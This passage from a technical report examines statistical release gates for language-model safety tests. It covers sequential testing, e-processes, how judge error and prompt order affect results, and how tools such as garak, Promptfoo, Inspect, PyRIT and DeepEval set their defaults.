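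A reviewer can read the unsafe responses, remove the judge's mistakes and decide how serious the rest are, but this doesn't make up for having too few generations. If the only problem is a small sample, the reviewer is guessing whether the model should pass.

When a result is inconclusive, running more generations is usually the better first step, up to a maximum that the team sets in advance. If the result is still inconclusive at that maximum, a safety gate should block the release unless a named person overrules it. This keeps the burden of proof on the release, as in a non-inferiority test.

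The team also has to decide whether to judge prompts separately or together. AgentAssay judges each scenario separately, and if none fails but at least one is inconclusive, the whole suite is inconclusive. If each of the 50 prompts counted as a scenario and got ten generations, even ten safe responses would leave an upper limit of 28% on a prompt's failure rate (own arithmetic), so no prompt could pass a 4% ceiling. A three-valued gate on a suite this small therefore needs to pool the prompts.

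### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Running more generations until the result is clear invalidates an ordinary statistical test. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the results determine when to stop.

Suppose a team checks the accepted model after every generation, using a one-sided binomial test against the 2% baseline, and blocks the release as soon as the p-value is below 5%. If the first response is unsafe, the p-value is 2% and the gate blocks immediately. The gate also blocks if there are two failures within the first 18 generations or three within the first 41.

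Each check is another chance for a false alarm. Within 100 generations, this gate blocks the unchanged model about 14% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a single test at the end. Within 500, it does so about 20% of the time, compared with 4.7% (own arithmetic). Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is certain if there is no limit on the number of generations.

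The three-valued rule has the same weakness if a team extends inconclusive runs. An agent whose true pass rate is just under 85% would wrongly pass a single test of 200 trials roughly 2.5% of the time. If the team checks at 50, 100 and 200 trials and stops at the first clear verdict, the rate rises to roughly 5% (own arithmetic). A Bonferroni correction is enough for three planned checks, but checking after every generation needs a different kind of test.

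### Wald's sequential test

The classic solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate (here 2%), an unacceptable one (here 5%) and the two error rates it will tolerate. If a model's true failure rate is 2%, the gate may block it in 5% of runs, and if the true rate is 5%, the gate may pass it in 10% of runs.

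After each generation, the gate calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at a 5% failure rate than at a 2% rate. An unsafe response multiplies this ratio by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. A safe response multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so after n generations with f failures the score is

f × ln(0.05 / 0.02) + (n − f) × ln(0.95 / 0.98) ≈ 0.916f − 0.031(n − f)

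The gate blocks when the score reaches an upper boundary, passes when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise runs another generation. The boundaries come from the error rates:

upper = ln(0.90 / 0.05) = ln 18 ≈ 2.89

lower = ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ −2.25

The upper boundary works because every run that ends in a block is at least 18 times as likely at a failure rate of 5% as at 2%. If the gate blocks a model with a 5% failure rate in 90% of runs, it can block one with a 2% failure rate in at most 90%/18 = 5% of runs. Likewise, at the lower boundary, a run that ends in a pass is at most 0.105 times as likely at 5% as at 2%, so if 95% of runs pass at 2%, at most 10% pass at 5%.

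In practice the gate needs only a table of counts (own arithmetic).

| Failures so far | Blocks if they all occur within the first | Passes on reaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 73 generations |
| 1 | – | 103 |
| 2 | – | 134 |
| 3 | – | 164 |
| 4 | 28 generations | 195 |
| 5 | 59 | 225 |
| 6 | 89 | 256 |

A run with no failures passes after 73 generations, while four failures in a row at the start block the release immediately. Each additional failure delays a pass by about 30 generations.

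The average length of a run is the average final score divided by the average change in score per generation. At a 2% failure rate, the average change is 0.02 × 0.916 − 0.98 × 0.031, or about −0.0121. The score ends near −2.25 in 95% of runs and near 2.89 in the other 5%, for an average of about −1.99. Dividing −1.99 by −0.0121 gives about 164 generations. At a 5% failure rate, the same calculation gives about 146.

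A fixed-size test of the new version against a known 2% baseline would need about 289 generations for the same error rates, so the sequential test saves 40 to 50% of the generations on average (own arithmetic). *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers to a reasoning question. According to the paper, if the observations are independent and all have the same failure rate, no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average at either of the two chosen failure rates.

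The actual error rates differ slightly from the planned ones because a failure usually raises the score past 2.89 rather than exactly to it. For this gate, the false alarm rate is about 4% and the rate of missed regressions is about 10% (own arithmetic).

### Failure rates between the two hypotheses

Wald's test takes longest when the true failure rate is between the two rates the team chose. I calculated the table's figures using his approximations, which ignore how far the test statistic overshoots the boundary when the test stops.

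| True failure rate | Chance of a block | Average generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | under 0.1% | 85 |
| 2% | 5% | 164 |
| 3.3% | 44% | 228 |
| 5% | 90% | 146 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 45 |

At a failure rate of 3.3%, the effects of failures and safe responses on the score cancel out on average, so the score moves up and down at random until it reaches a boundary. Roughly one run in ten takes more than 500 generations (own arithmetic), and the verdict is not much better than a coin toss. The team should therefore choose the two rates so that either verdict is acceptable for any rate between them.

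Because a run can take so long, the gate needs a cap on the number of generations. A run that reaches the cap without crossing a boundary is inconclusive, so a capped sequential test also has three verdicts. With a cap of 300 generations, the outcomes are roughly as follows (own arithmetic).

| True failure rate | Pass | Block | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| 5% | 9% | 78% | 13% |

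If the team blocks releases after inconclusive runs, false alarms rise to about 15%, whereas allowing those releases means missing about 22% of models with a 5% failure rate. Doubling the cap to 600 generations leaves only about 1% of runs inconclusive at either rate, and the average number of generations hardly changes because few runs get that far.

A cap on trials that suits one gate can be too low for another. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 trials per scenario in ordinary build pipelines, to detect drops of at least 15 percentage points in the pass rate. With that cap, the safety gate in the example could block a version but never pass one, because passing takes at least 73 generations even with no failures.

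Before setting the gate, the team also has to convert its two failure rates into the rates the judge would report. With a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, a model with a true failure rate of 2% has a measured rate of 4.7%. A sequential gate set for measured rates of 2% and 5% would block that model most of the time.

### The order of the prompts

Wald's calculation assumes that every generation has the same chance of failing. Real prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a failure, so their order matters when a test can stop early, unlike in a test with a fixed number of generations.

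The order of the prompts can change the verdict on the same model. Suppose ten of the 50 prompts fail 10% of the time and the other forty never fail, for an average of 2%. If the gate runs the forty safe prompts first, it passes the model after 73 generations without sending any of the risky ones. If it starts with ten generations of each risky prompt, it is effectively testing a model with a 10% failure rate and will almost certainly block the release.

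Batching can have the same effect. If one prompt always fails and the gate sends it ten times in a row, the score rises by more than nine points. Six consecutive failures are enough to block a release from any undecided score (own arithmetic), even though a suite in which one prompt in 50 always fails and the rest always pass has an average failure rate of exactly 2%.

Choosing a prompt at random for every generation removes the problem, because each generation then has a 2% chance of failing regardless of earlier results. But in a clean run of 73 generations, this would leave about 11 of the 50 prompts unsent (own arithmetic). A better method is to send every prompt once in random order, reshuffle the suite and repeat. Failures within each pass are then spread slightly more evenly than with independent draws, which should, if anything, make the error rates a little lower.

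Shuffling doesn't make related results independent. BSI's factory inspection standard, *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, assumes that defects occur randomly and independently. If one fault in an item is likely to cause others, it advises recording only whether the item conforms. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models understand price charts, likewise scores whole episodes because random ordering would not remove the dependence within an episode. In a safety suite, several variants of one jailbreak may need to count as a single observation.

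Early stopping also leaves little data on each prompt. After 73 generations, each of the 50 prompts has run once or twice, which is far too few runs to apply the per-prompt limits that catch concentrated regressions. A team that wants to apply those limits has to keep generating after the pooled test has passed, or run a separate test.

### Evidence that stays valid at any time

Recent work on language models uses the e-process, a more flexible relative of Wald's test that keeps a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines it as a measure that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis, whatever rule decides when to stop. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the measure ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality.

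Wald's ratio is the simplest example. If the true failure rate is 2%, each generation multiplies the ratio by 2.5 with probability 0.02 and by 0.969 with probability 0.98, so the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969, which is 1. Statisticians call this a fair bet because someone who stakes a dollar on the model being worse can't expect to gain if it isn't. If the dollar ever grows to 20, either the true failure rate is above 2% or an event with a probability of at most 5% has happened.

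A gate built this way blocks a version when the ratio reaches 20, rather than Wald's boundary of 18. To pass a version, it needs a second e-process against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 5%. Each failure multiplies this e-process by 0.4, and each safe response multiplies it by 1.032. The gate passes the version when the e-process reaches 10. A run with no failures then passes after 75 generations instead of 73 (own arithmetic).

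For those two generations, the team can stop for any reason without raising either error rate. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* lists some common reasons: the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model, or the interim results look decisive. The team can also pause an inconclusive run and resume it the next day, as long as it keeps the earlier results and the model and judge stay the same.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes instead of Wald's test, partly because Wald's guarantee isn't designed for hypotheses that change with the data. The paper's hypothesis is about whichever answer is currently in the lead, and the lead can change. A release gate with two fixed rates doesn't have this problem, but it would if the team decided after seeing the first hundred results that 5% was too strict.

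The extra flexibility matters more for red-teaming, where testers choose each prompt in light of earlier results. Zhou and colleagues developed a method for such audits, which often use only 10 to 50 cases. It uses one e-process to test the claim that the system performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs, and another to test the claim that the auditor's search will find a group where it doesn't. They compare the pair to the rules for stopping a clinical trial early when a drug clearly works or clearly won't. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

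Finding a bad group proves that the system has a weakness, but failing to find one rules out a weakness only if the auditor's search was good enough to find any that existed. Results from hand-picked difficult prompts also can't be used to estimate an average failure rate. A team that uses this method to look for new weaknesses may still need a fixed suite for comparing releases.

Much of the other recent work aims to save computing time while a model answers a question, as *ConSol* does. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to release gating. It compares the average stopping times of several betting-based tests on synthetic data.

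### AgentAssay's claimed saving of 78%

Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test cut the number of trials by 78% with the same error guarantees. He ran 7,605 trials across five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code). He is the sole author and tested his own framework. The tasks were ordinary agent work, and he notes that he did not evaluate adversarial settings.

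The 78% figure comes from a comparison on four of the models, in which the fixed test used 100 trials and the sequential test always stopped after 22 because the agents never failed. It is therefore the saving in trials when there are no failures, which can be calculated from the formula without running an agent. In the safety example, a run with no failures saves 75%, but the accepted model sometimes fails, so the average saving is only 43% (own arithmetic).

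Because no agent's pass rate fell, the experiment also does not measure how often the sequential test catches a regression. Bhardwaj describes 25 independent repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and task. The fixed test alone would have needed 25,000 trials for those repetitions, more than three times the total he ran (own arithmetic), so many of them must have shared data.

His worked example also contains errors. It tests for a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, with 5% false alarms and 10% misses. He gives 109 trials for the fixed test, and averages for the sequential test of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. His formulas give about 189 for the fixed test and about 54 for the sequential test in both cases. His fixed-test formula is also the wrong one for this comparison, because it is for comparing two measured rates, while his sequential test compares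 one agent with a fixed threshold. A fixed test against a threshold needs about 101 trials, so the sequential test saves a little under half (own arithmetic), much the same as in the safety example.

AgentAssay's larger savings are less relevant to a release gate. Bhardwaj reports that the full system saves 100% by analysing stored records instead of running the agent, but he notes that a new version has no stored records, so checking it for a regression requires new runs. Another technique compares "behavioural fingerprints", such as which tools an agent uses and how long its answers are. He reports that it detected changes 86% of the time when pass rates detected none. He was still preparing experiments with planted regressions, so it isn't clear how many of those changes were for the worse.

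A safety team would need to change two features of the design before using it. The published gate algorithm stops sampling according to Wald's test but computes its verdict with an ordinary significance test, which assumes a fixed number of trials. The framework can also give the sequential test a head start based on earlier results. By Bhardwaj's bound, a misleading head start from up to 20 earlier trials could raise a 5% error rate to 37% in the worst case.

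A head start in a release gate counts the old version's good record in favour of the new one. If the gate began with credit for 50 safe generations, a new version would need only 23 more to pass. A model with a 5% failure rate would produce 23 safe responses in a row about 31% of the time (own arithmetic), so the gate would miss at least three times as many such regressions as the team planned for.

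## How testing tools and published guidance set their gates

A team that builds its gate on an existing tool inherits that tool's defaults, including how many times it sends each prompt and how many failures it allows. Five tools are widely used. NVIDIA's open-source scanner, garak, attacks a model with groups of prompts called probes. Promptfoo runs test cases from a configuration file, often as part of a software build. Inspect is AISI's framework for evaluating models, and PyRIT is Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit. DeepEval adds language-model tests to pytest, a standard testing program for Python.

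The table draws on garak's configuration reference, Promptfoo's *Command line*, UK AISI's *Options*, Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.PromptSendingAttack* and DeepEval's *Flags and Configs*. A tool that lists no default presumably runs each test once.

| Tool | Default generations per prompt | How it combines repeats | Interval | Comparison with a baseline | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
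| garak | 5 | failure rate, plus a FAIL mark for any unsafe response | 95% bootstrap, on by default | none listed | May 2026 |
| Promptfoo | none listed | pass rate against a threshold, 100% by default | none listed | none listed | May 2026 |
| Inspect | 1 | mean | standard error; Wilson interval optional | none listed | October 2026 |
| PyRIT | 1 | repeats only after a failed attack | no setting | no setting | February 2026 |
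| DeepEval | none listed | not stated | none listed | yes, with an account | November 2026 |

UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 0.3.287, released on 31 October, as the newest version of Inspect.

### How the tools summarize repeated results

garak is the only tool of the five with a documented default above one generation. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, which covers garak on the company's own platform, also gives five and advises raising the number for statistical confidence. garak's README still gives ten, so a team should set the number itself. It also explains that a probe gets a FAIL if any attempt produced bad behaviour, with the failure rate alongside.

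To compute its bootstrap interval, garak draws thousands of new samples from the results and measures how much the failure rate varies. It adjusts the interval for the known error rates of its detectors (its judges) and requires at least 30 results. But like the normal interval, a bootstrap interval shrinks to a single value when no response fails. With 30 generations and a 2% failure rate, about 55% of runs have no failures (own arithmetic).

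garak scores a group of probes by its worst member. Its documentation advises against using the mean or median because they "hide a lot of information", which is the problem with a single pooled failure rate.

Inspect calls repeated generations "epochs" and averages their scores for each prompt before calculating anything else. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval for binary scores and lets a team calculate results by category or account for related prompts.

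Inspect's standard error includes variation between prompts, so it works for drawing conclusions about new prompts but is too large for comparing two versions on a fixed suite.

Inspect's alternatives to the mean include "pass_at_k" (at least one of k attempts is correct) and "pass_k_k" (all k are correct). If a refusal counts as correct, pass_at_k is far too lenient for a safety gate, because a prompt that the model refuses only half the time would score 99.9% on pass_at_10 (my calculation).

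DeepEval is the only one of the five with a documented baseline feature. A team can mark one run as official, and Confident AI, the hosted platform that works with DeepEval, compares later runs with it. In an ordinary build, DeepEval fails individual test cases. DeepEval's *Unit Testing in CI/CD* shows a refusal test with three labels: complied, refused and partial refusal. If the expected label is "refused", a partial refusal fails too. Counting partial refusals as failures would nearly triple the failure rate for Llama 3.1 8B in Larsen's experiment.

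### Retries, reruns and caches

Retries in PyRIT give the attack more chances to succeed, unlike retries in most software tests, which give the program more chances to pass. PyRIT makes no retries by default, so each prompt gets one attempt. Nine retries would make the gate stricter, because the model would fail a prompt if any of 10 attempts succeeded.

Microsoft also documents a lower-level retry for rate limits and empty responses, with up to ten attempts by default. It is meant to handle technical faults, not to sample the model again. But if a product's safety filter blocks an answer by returning nothing, this retry could resend the prompt until an answer gets through. The measured failure rate would then be higher than the rate for users who ask once.

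Promptfoo can rerun only the tests that failed last time, which is useful while an engineer is repairing a prompt but dangerous in a release gate. On the 50-prompt suite, accepting a pass on the second try would cut false alarms from 64% to 2%, but it would also raise the chance of passing a model with twice the failure rate from 13% to 92% (own arithmetic).

Repeating a test is useless if the tool returns a stored response. Promptfoo's command-line reference lists caching as off by default, but Promptfoo's documentation from July 2025 lists it as on, with responses kept for 14 days. A team can turn the cache off explicitly instead of relying on the default.

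DeepEval's chatbot example has a similar problem. Its script simulates the conversations once, before the tests begin, so repeating a test would probably score the same conversation again and measure variation in the judge's scoring rather than in the model's responses. In the single-turn examples, the test itself calls the model, so each repeat should produce a new response.

### Google's 100% rule

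Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for web developers in the Chrome documentation, recommends several layers of tests. In one layer, a team runs about 30 core cases with a language-model judge before every code merge. Google's example is an app that writes company mottos and chooses colours, and six of its 30 cases are adversarial. Google expects every case to pass and tells developers to stop and fix any failure.

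If each of the six adversarial cases failed 2% of the time, those cases alone would block an unchanged app in 11% of runs. If the failure rate doubled to 4%, all six would still pass in 78% of runs (own arithmetic). A team that merges ten times a day would get about one false alarm a day at the 2% rate.

The rule makes more sense for the behaviour Google wants from the app, which is to return an error for an unethical request before the model writes anything. If ordinary code decides whether a request is unethical, the result should be the same every time, so a single failure means something is broken. The test can still be flaky if a language model makes that decision.

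Google recommends testing on a fixed set of about 1,000 inputs before a major deployment, on the reasoning that a lower score can then only mean broken code. But when outputs are sampled, an unchanged app with a 2% failure rate would score lower than on its previous run nearly half the time (own arithmetic).

Google also says safety should be a strict 100% requirement in this larger test. Its sample code is less strict and gives a score of zero to any case with a toxic motto. If the gate averages the scores, a rise in toxic mottos from 2% to 4% lowers the average by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (own arithmetic). A team that copied the code would need a separate limit on toxic outputs.

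The last automatic test draws 1,000 new inputs at random from a large pool for each release and computes a bootstrap interval around the score. Google wants to prevent developers from tuning their prompts to the fixed set. For an app that fails 2% of the time, the interval would run from about 1.1% to 2.9% (our calculation), which is enough to show that the rate is below 4%. A fixed suite is still better for detecting small changes between versions.

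### Langfuse's margin

In *LLM regression testing*, Langfuse, a company that sells monitoring software for language-model applications, publishes a complete script for blocking a code change. The script runs the application once on each item in a fixed dataset, averages the scores and raises a `RegressionError` if an average falls below a threshold. The error fails the build, and a team can configure its code repository to refuse a change whose build fails.

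Despite its name, RegressionError relies on a threshold that the developer writes into the script, not on a comparison with an earlier version. Langfuse recommends setting the threshold below the baseline to allow for normal variation, for example at 0.80 when the baseline is 0.88. With 50 pass-or-fail items, that margin blocks an unchanged application about 3% of the time (own arithmetic), which is reasonable for an average quality score.

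The same eight-point margin would be far too wide for the safety suite. With a baseline pass rate of 98%, the gate would allow a failure rate of up to 10%, five times the accepted model's 2%. A team has to set the margin separately for each metric, based on its baseline rate and the number of generations.

Langfuse suggests datasets of tens to low hundreds of items for each code change. Below about 20 items, one flaky output moves the average by at least five points. For checks that must never flake, Langfuse recommends deterministic code instead of a language-model judge. That removes the judge's noise, but the model's answers still vary. Nguyen and colleagues also found that simple rules for recognizing refusals can be badly wrong.

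Langfuse recommends letting a judge's score block changes only once the baseline is steady and false alarms have stopped. Until then, the score should only trigger a warning. This is sensible, but false alarms will also stop if the band of acceptable scores is too wide to catch anything.

### Advice from laboratories and institutes

Mistral AI's *Reduce variance with multiple generations* warns that results from one generation per input may be unreliable when the temperature is above zero. Mistral's software can run each input several times, and it reports the mean and standard deviation for each input. The user chooses the number of runs.

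UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates as the main statistics the institute reports. It defines Pass@k as the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. This measure suits questions about capability better than comparisons between releases.

### A self-testing gate on a marketing assistant

Alexandre Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a gate used to make release decisions for a real application, an internal marketing assistant built from eight specialized agents and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every merge into the main code triggered a run that sent each scenario to the assistant once. The number of scenarios grew from 59 to 133 over four weeks.

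The gate had five conditions:

- at least 80% of tasks succeed
- at least 90% of multi-turn research tests preserve the context
- 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests pass
- at least 80% of answers that need a source cite one

A version that met all five targets got PROMOTE. If any score fell below 70% of its target, the version got ROLLBACK. Any other version got HOLD and went to an engineer. Maiorano set the targets from earlier internal runs, usually somewhat below the normal score.

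Of 38 runs, the first two ended in ROLLBACK, the other 36 in PROMOTE and none in HOLD. In those first two runs, only 50% of the answers that needed a source cited one. The gate would have promoted both versions without the citation rule, but removing the safety rule would not have changed any decision.

That comparison shows which rule caused the two rollbacks, but it is weak evidence that the gate catches regressions. The study counts a version as a severe failure when it falls below the gate's own limits, so the full gate catches every severe failure by definition.

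The safety score never changed between runs with the same number of scenarios. It was 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios and all nine with 86, and 96% in all eight with 106. Random failures would have made the score vary from run to run. The same tests may have failed every time, perhaps because the application screens its inputs with fixed rules. Whatever the reason, the study provides little evidence about how a 95% limit behaves when refusals are random.

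Maiorano also asked two people and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge 60 responses without seeing the gate's verdict. The two people agreed with each other on 83% of cases but with the gate on only 67% and 63%. The gate had failed 20 responses, most of them for being too slow, which no one could tell from the text. Gemini rejected nine of the 40 responses the gate had passed, including some with invented product features that structural checks alone had missed.

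The one run with 50 scenarios took 192 seconds because the gate ran the tests one after another. At that pace, generating 18 responses per prompt, enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4%, would take just under an hour (own arithmetic). That is slow for every merge but manageable for a release, and running tests in parallel would shorten it.

### The same settings on 50 prompts

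The next table applies these settings to the running example, treating a HOLD as a block. The last row uses ten repeats and a 97% pass-rate threshold, which Promptfoo's options appear to allow, and assumes that each repeat counts as a test. The figures are this report's own calculations from the binomial formula.

| Setting | Generations | Blocks at | Blocks the unchanged model | Passes a doubled failure rate | Suited to |
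|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo's default threshold, or Google's 100% rule | 50 | 1 failure | 64% | 13% | fixed filters and near-deterministic checks |
| garak's defaults, blocking on any FAIL | 250 | 1 failure | 99.4% | under 0.01% | finding weaknesses |
| The self-testing gate's 95% safety limit | 50 | 3 failures | 7.8% | 68% | catching a broken safeguard |
| Langfuse's eight-point margin | 50 | 6 failures | 0.05% | 99% | average quality scores |
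| Promptfoo with ten repeats and a 97% threshold | 500 | 16 failures | 4.7% | 15% | comparing failure rates between releases |

garak's result looks terrible only if a team treats FAIL as a release decision. As a scanner, it is supposed to find any prompt that works against the model, and more generations make it better at that job. The team can take the failure rate from garak's report and apply its own limit.

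Maiorano describes the 95% safety limit as near-zero tolerance, but it allows a 5% failure rate, two and a half times the accepted model's 2%. The ROLLBACK limit is even looser. On 50 prompts, a model whose failure rate had risen tenfold to 20% would almost always get HOLD and would get ROLLBACK only about 1% of the time (own arithmetic). Whether the gate stops such a model therefore depends mostly on what the engineer does after a HOLD.

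For healthcare applications, he suggests raising the safety limit to at least 99%. On 50 prompts with one generation each, a single failure gives a pass rate of 98%, so the model must pass every prompt. The gate would again block the accepted model 64% of the time. A team that wants a 99% limit needs a model that fails well below 1% of the time and enough generations to measure that rate.
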